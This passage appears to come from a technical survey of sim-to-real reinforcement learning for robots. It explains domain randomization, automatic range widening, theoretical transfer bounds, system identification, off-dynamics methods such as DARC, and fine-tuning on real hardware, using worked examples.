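*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) points out that training across randomized simulators optimizes average performance, not the worst case. Suppose the icy ramp's success rate is drawn uniformly between 0.70 and 0.95. The average rate is 0.825, which makes the ramp worth 8.25, so the policy trained this way takes it. In the worst case the ramp is worth only 7, so a robust policy takes the corridor. The range also matters, because if its lower limit falls below 0.65, the ramp's average value drops below the corridor's 8 and both policies take the corridor.

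Randomization can work very well when it varies the right quantity. If the warehouse simulator draws the slip rate for fast steps from the range 0 to 2%, the best policy drives fast for the last 11 steps, as it would if the engineer had known that the true rate was 1%.

The method also takes little computation, because it needs no adversary and works with ordinary learning algorithms. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a walking policy on 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, completing 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

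### Choosing what to vary and how widely

Engineers usually start by calibrating the simulator against the real machine, so that the settings vary around realistic values. They then vary whatever remains uncertain and affects the task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) varies mass, friction, motor controller gains and the delay before each action for two humanoid robots, and also pushes the robots at random.

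Other settings come from knowledge of a particular machine. *HuMBLE* (2026) varies joint friction for the Atlas humanoid because its ankle linkage tends to stick. The project also found that policies kept the ankles stiff, which caused no trouble in simulation but made real robots stumble when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, so it added uneven ground to the simulator, with a random height every 10 centimetres.

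An engineer has to add a missing effect to the simulator before varying it. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) added models of motor backlash and delayed actions. It also added two kinds of sensor noise. One stays constant for a whole run, like a calibration error, and the other changes at every step.

A sensible first range covers the measurement error plus the variation expected in deployment. If the range is too narrow, the policy does well in simulation and badly on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with hand-set ranges that they had not retuned after changing the hardware. It averaged 42.5 consecutive block rotations out of a possible 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand.

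An engineer can detect a randomization range that is too wide in simulation, because the policy learns slowly or becomes overly cautious. To measure the effect, the engineer can train a second policy only at the calibrated settings and compare the two policies at those settings.

*AffordSim* (2026) varied a banana's position over several ranges in training data, then tested the resulting policies on a real arm that had to put the banana on a plate. In deployment, the position varied within a 10-centimetre window. The best policy succeeded in 10% of trials when trained with no variation, 30% with a 10-centimetre range, 50% with 20 centimetres and 40% with 30. Each setting had 10 trials, so the last two results differ by a single trial. The policies learned from demonstrations, and the widest range used nine times as many as the narrowest, so extra data may explain part of the gain. Engineers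 can also fit the ranges to recordings from the real environment. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses this approach, which a later section covers.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Hand-tuning becomes impractical with dozens of parameters. Akkaya and colleagues, at OpenAI, introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens each range as the policy improves:

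1. Set the lower and upper limits of every parameter to its calibrated value.
2. In some training runs, fix one parameter at one of its limits, draw the others from their ranges and record how well the policy does.
3. Once there are enough results for that limit, move it outwards if their average is above a high threshold, or inwards if it is below a low one.
4. Repeat throughout training.

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" tested the method on a five-fingered hand that had to turn the faces of the cube. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. Solving a full scramble took 43 moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube.

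| Training | Average moves completed | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

*Results on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors to report the angles of its faces.*

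When the policy had to rely on cameras for the face angles, it completed half the scramble in two of ten trials and the full scramble in none. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Only the first two rows are a fair comparison of the ranges. The policies in the last two rows trained for months with more computing power, while the team changed the network and the simulator. Their training totaled about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The clearest evidence for automatic widening comes from the easier task of rotating a solid block. With equal training, the automatic method averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for hand-set ranges.

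Starting with narrow ranges and widening them also speeds up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, those with wider ranges took longer to learn, and all of them improved more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew during training.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the widening into an optimization problem:

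maximize the entropy of μ, subject to a success rate of at least α.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a single uniform range, it is the logarithm of the width. The DORAEMON method estimates the success rate under a slightly wider distribution by reweighting runs it has already collected, so it needs no separate tests at the limits. It also restricts how much the distribution can change in one update. If the success rate falls below α, the method looks for a nearby distribution under which the policy succeeds more often. The engineer must define success and choose α, but doesn't have to set a target range for each parameter.

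Both methods stop widening the ranges when the policy no longer performs well enough, which may happen before the ranges include the real environment. Suppose a policy always takes the ramp, the highest success rate in the range is 0.95 and α is 0.85. The lower limit can then fall only to 0.75, where the average success rate over the range is 0.85. If the real rate is 0.70, the real ramp lies outside the range. A lower α would let the range include it, and Tiboni and colleagues note that policies with a lower required success rate can generalize better for this reason.

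### Why memory helps

A policy with memory can infer the settings from what has just happened and adapt to them, while a policy that sees only the current state has to use one compromise for all the settings it might face. In the two-door example, a robot that remembers its first result collects nearly twice as much reward as one without memory. This gain requires the arrangement to stay the same during a run, so the simulator draws its settings once per run rather than at every step.

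Engineers give the policy memory by supplying a fixed number of recent observations and actions, as Tiboni and colleagues do, or by using a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next. The cube-turning hand uses a recurrent network. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube in each trial took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds.

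Some of that improvement came from the cube settling into a better position in the hand. To isolate the effect of memory, Akkaya and colleagues erased the network's internal values partway through a trial and left everything else unchanged. The next flip took longer, but later flips got faster again. When they disabled a random joint instead, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined.

They also trained a small separate network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's internal values. At the start of a run, its accuracy was close to chance. Within ten seconds, it predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for mass stayed between 50% and 60%. The policy seems to retain information mainly about the properties that affect how it should move.

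### Teacher-student training

Learning to walk and learning to infer the ground's properties at the same time is hard. Many engineers who work on legged robots separate the two. As and colleagues trace this set-up to work by Joonho Lee and others in 2020 on four-legged robots crossing difficult terrain. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher policy in the randomized simulators, giving it information that a real robot would not have, such as the exact friction and the shape of the ground.
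2. Train a student policy to copy the teacher, using only the recent readings of sensors that the real robot has. The student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the correct action for each state the student reaches.
3. Put only the student on the real robot.

The teacher's task is easier because it doesn't have to infer the settings, and the student has a correct answer to copy at every step. But the teacher never needs to gather information, so the student doesn't learn to either.

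Suppose the ramp's success rate is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.70, and tapping the ice reveals which but reduces the return by 0.1. Tapping first and then choosing the better route gives an average return of 8.65. The teacher is given the rate, so it never taps, and it takes the ramp half the time and the corridor the other half. A student that copies those proportions without access to the rate averages 8.125, less than the 8.25 it would average by always taking the ramp.

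Akkaya and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the extra information only to the network that estimates returns during training. The policy still learns from reward, so it can discover that a test gains more reward than it loses.

### When randomization provably transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, bound how much less reward a policy trained across randomized simulators earns in the real environment than the best policy for that environment. They assume that the simulator has M versions, one of which matches reality exactly, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return over them. The policy can base its actions on its whole history. They also assume that in every version, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

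For the main step of the proof, suppose some policy loses at most C in every version. The randomized policy has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses over all M versions therefore add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real version is also at most MC.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If every two versions differ clearly in at least one state and action, the robot can run tests there, rule out the wrong versions and then act optimally. For a task of H steps, the resulting bound on the loss grows only as the cube of log H. If some versions are nearly identical, the robot may never identify the right one, but the loss is still at most about

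D√(M³H),

leaving out constants and logarithms. No policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √H in general. The average loss per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer. A policy without memory has no such guarantee, because it can make the same mistake throughout the run, as in the two-door example.

These bounds explain why randomization can work, but they are too loose to guarantee a typical robot's performance. With M = 10 and D = 10, the second bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only for tasks of more than 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes at 50 decisions a second. The condition on D also excludes tasks with permanent failures, such as dropping a box that the robot can't pick up again. Without that condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

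For continuous ranges, 1/ν replaces M in the proof, where ν is the probability of drawing settings close to the real ones. Small changes near the real settings must also have little effect on the policy's return. Doubling the ranges of ten parameters can make ν about a thousand times smaller and the bound a thousand times weaker, which is a reason not to make the ranges wider than the uncertainty requires. Minimizing the largest regret, as in the work by Hu and colleagues on linear systems, avoids the 1/ν factor because a policy cannot offset a large loss in one version with small gains in the others.

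### Results on real robots

Naik and colleagues used a real four-legged robot to test the effect of randomizing friction during training. They trained two policies with varied body properties, one with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0 and the other with a fixed coefficient of 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. This suggests that randomizing friction helps, but if the two policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still occur with the fixed-friction policy about 10% of the time. On carpet, the policies were hard to tell apart.

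The difference was much larger on a slope at an indoor site that imitates the Moon's surface. A policy trained without randomization walked well on flat ground there, but fell in nine of ten trials when crossing the slope. The friction-trained policy fell in some trials. A third policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed or stopped partway. It may have learned to stop because falling was penalized, so a count of falls alone would overstate its success.

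Policies for humanoid robots also transfer well on ordinary floors. *BFM-Zero* (2025) compared how closely a humanoid followed six recorded movements in reality and in randomized simulation. The error was 42% larger in reality, but the difference was only about 0.7 degrees per joint.

Results for handling objects vary more. On six tasks requiring skilled use of a robot hand, *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports a gap between simulated and real success rates of 28.5 percentage points with plain randomization, 19.2 with automatic widening, and 8.3 when a vision-language model guided the ranges. The guided ranges also raised the real success rate by 12.4 points over plain randomization, so the smaller gap does not just reflect policies that fail both in simulation and in reality.

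Simulated demonstrations can also replace real ones. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to objects and handle them. A model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 43.3% of real trials, compared with 46.7% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. In five settings that the real demonstrations did not cover, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations that were more varied succeeded in 69% of 100 trials, compared with 23% for the model trained on real ones. The larger number of demonstrations probably helped, in addition to their variety.

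### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes widespread industrial use of walking robots trained in simulation, but moving objects skillfully within a robot hand remains difficult. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes a robotics executive's explanation for the difference: "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer moves in response to the hand, and a small error in the simulated forces between them can produce a technique that works only in simulation.

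Walking also leaves more room for correction than handling objects does. A robot that steps a centimetre too far forward can adjust at the next step, whereas a robot hand with one finger a centimetre out of place may drop the object.

Varying the friction coefficient doesn't help if the simulator has the wrong surfaces touching. *ConCent* (2026) argues that both randomization and parameter estimation have fundamental limits when the simulated contact structure is inaccurate. For example, Akkaya and colleagues first built their simulated Rubik's cube from pieces with sharp edges, and it jammed unless its faces were almost perfectly aligned. They had to bevel the edges by 1.4 millimetres, as manufacturers do with real cubes.

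Contact-rich tasks can transfer when the simulator models the contact well. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) trained policies for a flexible, tendon-driven arm that touches objects along its whole body. The real arm grasped objects in 16 of 21 trials and operated a switch in 18 of 23, slightly above the 73% success rate on each task in simulation.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

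Some robots must also limit a harmful quantity, such as the number of collisions. Engineers assign a cost c(s, a) to taking action a in state s and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit d. Ordinary randomization applies this limit to the average over the simulators, so the expected total on the real robot may still exceed d.

As and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. In a version of their example, the more rewarding action causes harm with probability 0.51 in every simulator, and the other with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the probability of harm must not exceed 0.51, the more rewarding action meets this limit in every mixture of the simulators but exceeds it in reality.

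Their method, SPiDR, makes an action more costly where the simulators disagree about its result. At each step of training, several simulators with different settings start from the same state, take the same action and predict the next state. The method adds up the variances of the predicted quantities, such as position and speed, to get v(s, a), and trains the policy with the cost

c(s, a) + λv(s, a).

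If all the simulators predict that a robot will stop in nearly the same place on dry ground, the penalty there is small. If their predictions on ice range over half a metre, the penalty for crossing the ice is large, and the policy avoids it unless the reward outweighs the penalty. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

The guarantee comes from a relative of the simulation lemma. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

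γL/(1−γ) × (the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real kernels),

where L limits how fast the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one. If the penalty λv is at least γL/(1−γ) times the largest such distance at every state and action, any policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in reality.

Simulation alone cannot confirm that condition. As and colleagues prove that v can replace the distance if the real kernel is close to the average simulated one in KL divergence and the predictions always vary by some minimum amount, but an error term remains for the mismatch between the two kernels. When all the simulators are wrong in the same way, v may be zero exactly where the robot needs protection. In the original warehouse simulator, no value of friction or mass makes the grip fail, so the predictions agree and driving fast carries no penalty.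 As and colleagues also recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it during trials on the real system, so the first deployment is safe only if the initial value is large enough.

### When no setting matches reality

Like the parameter sets described earlier, randomization is limited to environments that the simulator can represent. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider it unlikely to succeed when no simulator setting matches the real system. Widening the ranges does not necessarily help. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a car in a simplified simulator and tested it in a more detailed one that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. The car still broke its safety limit when they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

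Broad randomization sometimes works even when the simulator is inaccurate. Akkaya and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated cube closely, yet the real hand sometimes solved a fully scrambled cube. The hand could also turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, although the team did not measure how often. Naik and colleagues' friction-trained policy crossed a slope in some trials after training only on flat ground.

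These cases show that a policy needs training environments that require the same corrections as the real one, even if they don't match it exactly. One kind of variation can sometimes substitute for another. Akkaya and colleagues deliberately made such a substitution by adding disturbances from randomly generated networks to represent physical effects that their simulator lacked.

The kind of variation used in training matters, as tests on the humanoid robot TOCABI show. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared ordinary randomization, which changes properties such as mass and friction, with training that disturbs the torques at the robot's joints. On the laboratory floor, each method followed some commands more accurately than the other. On a gym mat six centimetres thick, which gives way under the foot, every policy trained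 with ordinary randomization fell, while every policy trained with torque disturbances crossed it. Apparently only the torque disturbances had prepared the robot for ground that moves.

An engineer whose policy fails on the robot should therefore look for an effect missing from the simulator before widening the existing randomization ranges. *HuMBLE*, for example, added uneven ground to stop its robots stumbling.

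## Using a small amount of data from the real environment

If no simulator setting matches reality, the missing information has to come from real runs. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task when the robot follows the simulator's best policy, takes some random actions to look for better ones, and learns from the results.

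### A lock that random actions cannot open

The proof uses a combination lock problem, in which a robot on a narrow path chooses at each step whether to continue or leave. Once it leaves, it can't return. Leaving at once earns a reward of 0.5, leaving later earns slightly less, and still being on the path at the end earns 1. The simulator is exact except at the second-to-last step, where continuing succeeds with probability 1/4 in simulation and 3/4 in reality.

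Staying on the path is worth 0.25 in the simulator, so the best policy there leaves immediately. Staying is worth 0.75 in reality, but the robot has to reach the second-to-last step to discover this, and the simulator's best policy never gets there.

If a fraction ζ (zeta) of the actions are random, the robot continues at each step with probability ζ/2 and reaches the decisive step with probability (ζ/2)^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. In a 20-step task, it reaches that step in about one run in 524,000 if all actions are random, and in about one in 5 × 10²⁴ if only a tenth are.

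Let e be the TV distance between simulator and reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a simulator and two possible real environments, both within e of it. Unless the robot collects on the order of 2^H real runs, its expected loss is at least e/32 in one of the two environments. A robot that learns without a simulator, by following its current best guess and sometimes acting at random, still needs about 2^(H/2) runs.

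### Transferring exploration instead of the solution

The robot can still learn in simulation to stay on the path, because the simulator's dynamics are correct there. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore transfer policies that explore well in simulation, even if those policies don't solve the task.

They prove that this works in low-rank MDPs. As in the factor models described earlier, the next-state probabilities are linear in d features of the state and action. The learner knows the simulator's features but not the real environment's, and it can only run the simulator from the start, without resetting it to chosen states. The method has four steps:

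1. In the simulator, train a set of policies for each step that together reach every direction of the feature space.
2. In reality, follow one of these policies up to a randomly chosen step, then act at random until the end of the run.
3. Estimate action values from the real data by least-squares regression, working backwards from the last step.
4. Run both the resulting policy and the simulator's best policy in reality, and keep whichever scores higher.

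Step 2 needs random actions because the real environment's features can differ from the simulator's. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example where a policy covers the simulator's features perfectly but never takes the two actions that matter in reality. They show that, when the simulator is close enough, the exploratory policies get within a logarithmic number of steps of the states that matter. Random actions only have to cover those remaining steps, which keeps the total number of runs polynomial.

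"Close enough" means

e ≤ λ / (64dHA³),

where A is the number of actions and λ measures how well the simulator's policies can reach the hardest direction in feature space. If this holds, the method finds a policy within ε of the best real one after about

d²H¹⁶/ε⁸

real runs, leaving out constants and logarithms. The closeness condition doesn't depend on ε, so a fixed simulator can help the robot reach any accuracy. But halving ε takes 256 times as many runs.

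These numbers are far from practical. For a 20-step lock, the condition requires e to be below about 0.000006. At that value, the simulation lemma already limits the loss of the simulator's best policy to about 0.005. According to the bound, improving on that takes more than 10⁴⁰ runs, whereas random actions would reach the decisive step about once in half a million runs. The theorem is evidence that a simulator can help when its best policy fails, but it gives no usable estimate of how much data a robot needs.

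The exponential comparison also applies only to simple exploration. Other algorithms can learn low-rank MDPs in a polynomial number of runs without a simulator, but most rely on computations that are often infeasible in practice. A simulator makes it possible to use a simple method instead.

In experiments, exploration transfer works well outside the theorem's conditions. It quickly opened the lock described above, where e is 0.5. Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm that had to push a 75-millimetre-wide puck to the edge of a table. They trained 15 exploratory policies in simulation, rewarding each for making progress on the task and for reaching states that distinguished it from the others. On the real arm, these policies collected data for a standard learning algorithm, and the arm learned the task in all six trials. Fine-tuning the best policy from simulation on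 data it collected itself failed in all six of its trials, although its training had included domain randomization. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme in favour of exploration would occur about once in 924 experiments.

In a simulated reaching task, exploratory policies trained only to differ from one another did worse than those also trained to complete the task, so exploration seems to be more useful when it stays near a solution.

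### When data from the simulator cannot help

A more general question is whether any method can use the simulator to reduce the amount of real data it needs. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case none can. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, learning from real data alone takes about

H³SA/ε²

real samples. Suppose the learner also has data from a source environment, such as a simulator, and knows only that the real kernel is within α of it in TV distance. If α is at least 48ε/H², some pairs of environments still require that many real samples, up to a constant factor.

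As α grows, the need for real data rises abruptly from none to the full amount. With H = 100 and ε = 0.02, no real data are necessary if α is below one in a million, by the simulation lemma. Once α reaches about one in ten thousand, the worst case requires the full amount. Detecting errors of that size takes a great deal of real data, but over 100 steps they can change which action is best.

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) proves that learning to do well across similar environments can be intractable, even when their dynamics are identical and deterministic and their rewards differ only slightly. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that this result does not cover low-rank MDPs.

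Knowing more about where the environments differ changes the answer. Qu and colleagues consider cases where each state-action pair either has identical dynamics in both environments or differs by at least β in TV distance. Their algorithm, HySRL, first explores the real environment to find the pairs that differ. It then collects further real data only for those pairs and relies on the source data for the rest. If |B| pairs differ and the robot can reach every pair with probability at least σ, it needs about

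H³|B|/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

real samples. The second term is the cost of finding the differences, and it doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

Suppose a grid has 16 cells, 4 moves and 20 steps per run, and 6 of its 64 state-action pairs differ between the source and real environments, with σ = β = 0.5. For ε = 0.1, learning from real data alone takes about 51 million samples, and HySRL takes about 11 million. For ε = 1, learning from real data alone takes only about half a million samples, fewer than HySRL would need to find the differences, so HySRL ignores the source data. In a test on a grid of this size, HySRL found the best policy with about a million real samples, and learning from real data alone was slower. A million samples is 50,000 runs, which is a lot for a world of 16 cells. HySRL must also try every pair often enough to check it, which is unacceptable if one of them is dangerous, such as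 a move at the top of a staircase.

*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that differences be either zero or large. Instead, the engineer supplies an upper limit on the difference for each state and action. While exploring, the algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's value. One uses only real data. The other pools real and source data and adds an allowance for the largest error the source data could cause. The algorithm uses the lower estimate, so a poor source can't make it perform worse than learning from real data alone, as long as the limits are correct.

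With such a limit, source data can reduce the number of real trials needed when the possible error is small compared with the difference between actions. The icy ramp has a simulated success rate of 0.95, and it is better than the corridor if its real rate is above 0.80. If the engineer knows that the simulator is within 0.05 of reality, the ramp is the right choice and no real crossings are necessary. If the simulator could be off by 0.30, the ramp's real rate could be as low as 0.65, and only real crossings can show which route is better.

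Wu and colleagues point out that, without some prior knowledge of how the environments differ, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over using real data alone. They offer a version that tries several guesses and favours those that work. If the difference is large, its guarantee is weaker than ordinary learning's by a factor of about H√(SA), which is 160 for the 16-cell grid.

Practical methods for using a small amount of real data all assume something about how the simulator is wrong. They can greatly reduce the amount of real data needed when that assumption holds.

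### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification assumes that the simulator has the right structure and only its settings are wrong. The engineer records real transitions and finds the settings that best reproduce them:

φ̂ = the φ that maximizes Σ log P_φ(s′ | s, a).

The policy then trains in the corrected simulator.

When only one setting is unknown, a few real runs can be enough to correct the simulator. Suppose the warehouse engineer adds a slip rate for fast steps to the simulator and estimates it by letting the real robot drive fast for five runs, then dividing the number of drops by the number of fast steps. In about 94% of cases, at least two of the five runs end in a drop, and the estimate is at least 0.4%. A policy trained with such an estimate collects at least 89 in the real warehouse, compared with 63.4 before the correction and 90.6 for the best possible policy.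 But the engineer had to know that slips were the problem, because five runs would not have been enough to search through every way the warehouse might differ.

Fitting more settings is harder because different combinations can produce the same data. For example, doubling both a robot's mass and its motor strength leaves its acceleration unchanged, so acceleration data can determine only the ratio of the two. Offline domain randomization therefore fits a distribution over settings instead of a single value, and trains the policy across that distribution. The distribution is narrower for settings that the data determine well.

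The choice of runs also matters. The warehouse robot needs 299 fast steps for a 95% chance of seeing a slip. Its cautious policy drives fast for only the last 11 steps of each run, so collecting that many would take about 29 runs, compared with about five if the robot drove fast throughout. Weighing the robot would separate its mass from its motor strength in one measurement. A method called ASID automates the choice of runs by using the simulator to find movements that would reveal the unknown settings.

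Calibrating a simulator doesn't work if none of its possible settings match the real environment. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, tested ASID and DROPO, an offline domain randomization method, on a real robot arm. The tasks included hammering a nail with high and variable friction, fitting a table leg into a hole, and pushing a towel that the simulator represented as a rigid puck, which no calibration could make behave like a towel. Both methods did poorly, as did several kinds of domain randomization.

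### Learning a correction to the simulator

If the simulator leaves something out, a model trained on real data can supply it. The simplest version, a residual model, predicts the simulator's error and adds it to the simulated next state:

s′ = f(s, a) + g(s, a),

where f is the simulator and g is the learned correction. Because f already accounts for most of the motion, g can often be simpler than a model learned from nothing. A gripper that always stops a millimetre short needs only a constant correction, which a few movements would reveal.

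Grounded simulators correct the policy's action instead. A model trained on real data predicts where the real robot would end up, and a second model finds the action that would take the simulated robot there. The simulator executes that action, so the policy trains as if it were controlling the real robot. *Dual Action Policy for Robust Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Chen, 2024) reports that how well this works depends heavily on which states and actions the real data cover. Once training changes the policy, it may visit states where the correction is only a guess. The recordings of the Digit humanoid were inadequate for the same reason, since they contained no valid backward walking.

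*MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the real dynamics from source and real data, with about 200 source transitions for every real one. It maps each environment's actions separately to a shared representation and learns one dynamics model that both environments use from there. This should suit a mismatch that acts like a changed command, such as a weak motor, because the model can learn everything except how strongly the motor responds from the plentiful source data.

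### Penalizing transitions that look simulated

Off-dynamics reinforcement learning leaves the simulator alone and changes the reward. In DARC, which Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, the policy trains in the simulator with an extra reward of

Δr = log P_real(s′ | s, a) − log P_sim(s′ | s, a).

A transition that is equally likely in both environments gets no correction. One that is common in simulation but rare in reality gets a penalty, so the policy learns not to rely on it.

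DARC estimates Δr with two classifiers, without modelling either environment. The first takes a state, an action and the next state, and predicts whether they came from simulation or reality. The second makes the same prediction from the state and action alone. Subtracting the second prediction from the first removes the effect of some states and actions being more common in one dataset, and leaves the effect of the dynamics. Leaving out the second classifier made performance considerably worse. Because there were so few real transitions, Eysenbach and colleagues also had to add noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting.

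The DARC experiments used four tasks with simulated robots, in which the "real" robot had a broken joint or faced an obstacle that was missing from the training simulator. On three tasks, DARC matched or beat ordinary training in the target environment while using 5 to 10 times fewer transitions from it. Fine-tuning the policy trained in the simulator did as well as DARC on two of the tasks.

DARC assumes that everything that can happen in reality can also happen in the simulator, which is false for the warehouse robot. When the robot takes a fast step and keeps the box, the correction is ln(0.99/1) ≈ −0.01. A fast step is then worth 0.99 and a slow one 0.9, so the robot still drives fast throughout. Early in a run, a 1% chance of dropping the box lowers expected reward by about 0.9, but DARC doesn't account for this loss because drops never occur in the simulator.

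Even when both environments allow the same outcomes, the correction depends on how much a transition's probability differs between simulation and reality, not on how much the transition affects reward. Suppose the ramp's real success rate is 0.70. The correction is −0.31 for a success and +1.79 for a failure, which averages −0.20 over simulated crossings. DARC therefore values the ramp at 9.3, although its real value is 7, below the corridor's 8. If rewards ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the same correction would put the ramp at 0.75, below the corridor's 0.80, and the robot would choose the corridor. The choice can therefore depend on the units of the reward. DARC suits simulators that allow something impossible in reality, such as moving a broken joint or passing through a wall, because the penalty is then very large. It gives little protection against rare failures that are missing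 from the simulator.

The obstacle task also violated the assumption, since the robot could bounce off the obstacle only in the target environment. DARC still succeeded, probably because it only had to discourage running through the obstacle's location.

Ng and Chen identify two more weaknesses. The same action has to earn reward in the simulator and look realistic, and these aims can conflict. Classifier errors can also make an unrealistic transition look safe. In their method, the policy outputs two actions, one for the simulator and one for the real robot. The method also adds exploration where its models are uncertain. In simulated tests, it beat the methods they compared it with.

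Other successors keep only the source transitions whose estimated values agree with the real data, or give more weight to transitions that look real. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on a common set of tasks with changed friction, gravity, joints and limb sizes, and none was best across all the changes. For most tasks with recorded target data, the methods got 5,000 transitions, which a robot making 50 decisions a second would collect in 100 seconds.

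*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same number for each task. Its target environments, like those in *ODRL*, are modified simulators. Another limit of selecting or reweighting source data, according to *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that it cannot produce behaviour that the data do not contain. For example, if every recorded robot walked normally, reweighting the records will not show how to walk with a broken ankle.

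### Mixing simulated and real data

In co-training, the policy learns from simulated and real data together. This takes little extra work, but the simulated data can outweigh the real data. Suppose the real robot crosses the ramp 20 times and succeeds 14 times, while the simulator supplies 20,000 crossings with a success rate of 0.95. Pooling them gives an estimate of 0.95, the same as from simulation alone. Giving each source half the weight gives 0.825, so the robot still takes the ramp. It switches to the corridor only if the real data get more than 60% of the weight.

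If the simulated rate is known exactly and differs from the real rate by b, the weight on the real data that minimizes the average squared error is

b² / (b² + p(1−p)/n),

where p is the real success rate and n the number of real crossings. With n = 20, it is 0.86 if the simulator is wrong by 0.25, but only 0.11 if it is wrong by 0.02. The right mixture depends on the size of the simulator's error, which the engineer usually doesn't know. The engineer can choose the weight by cross-validation, like the radius of an uncertainty set.

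The evidence for mixing simulated and real data during live learning is weak. Yin and colleagues cite recent work that found minimal benefit from continuing to sample simulated data while a policy adapts to a new environment, because those data can lead to worse solutions. Mixing makes more sense when the real data are a small, fixed set that covers only part of the task.

### Fine-tuning on the robot

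Fine-tuning starts from the policy trained in simulation and continues training it on the real machine. It can correct errors that no simulator setting represents. But standard methods learn slowly, and performance often drops sharply at first as the policy loses what it learned in simulation.

Yin and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the simulator's estimate of how good each state is. Their method, simulation-guided fine-tuning or SGFT, changes the reward on the real robot to

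r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s),

where V_sim is the value learned in simulation, and optimizes only the next k steps. The added terms cancel from one step to the next. What remains is the real reward over k steps plus the simulated value of the state the robot reaches, apart from a constant. The simulator supplies the long-term goal, and the real data only have to teach the robot how to make short movements towards it.

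In the warehouse, looking one step ahead is enough. Suppose the robot has learned the 1% slip rate from real runs, and V_sim gives a dropped box a value of 0 and a held box a value of h, where h is the number of steps left after the current one. A fast step is then worth 1 + 0.99h and a slow one 0.9 + h, so driving fast is better only when h is below 10. The robot drives fast for the last 10 steps and collects 90.6 in the real warehouse, the same as the best policy to one decimal place. V_sim overestimates what the robot will earn, but it correctly ranks holding the box above dropping it.

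The theory requires slightly more than a correct ranking. In every state, some real action's reward plus the discounted V_sim of the next state must be at least V_sim of the current state. If this holds and V_sim is wrong by at most ε, SGFT's loss from that error is at most about γ^k ε when k is small. An earlier bound without the condition was larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ^k), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and k = 1. The warehouse simulator fails the condition because the reward in simulation is higher than any real policy can earn, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

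On the real arm, SGFT reached a 100% success rate at hammering and pushing within an hour of fine-tuning, and 70% at inserting the table leg within two hours. The arm made five decisions a second, so an hour yields at most 18,000 transitions. Ordinary fine-tuning methods learned more slowly and ended with worse policies. Yin and colleagues also report that tuning every method for the real robot took a lot of time, which these figures don't include.

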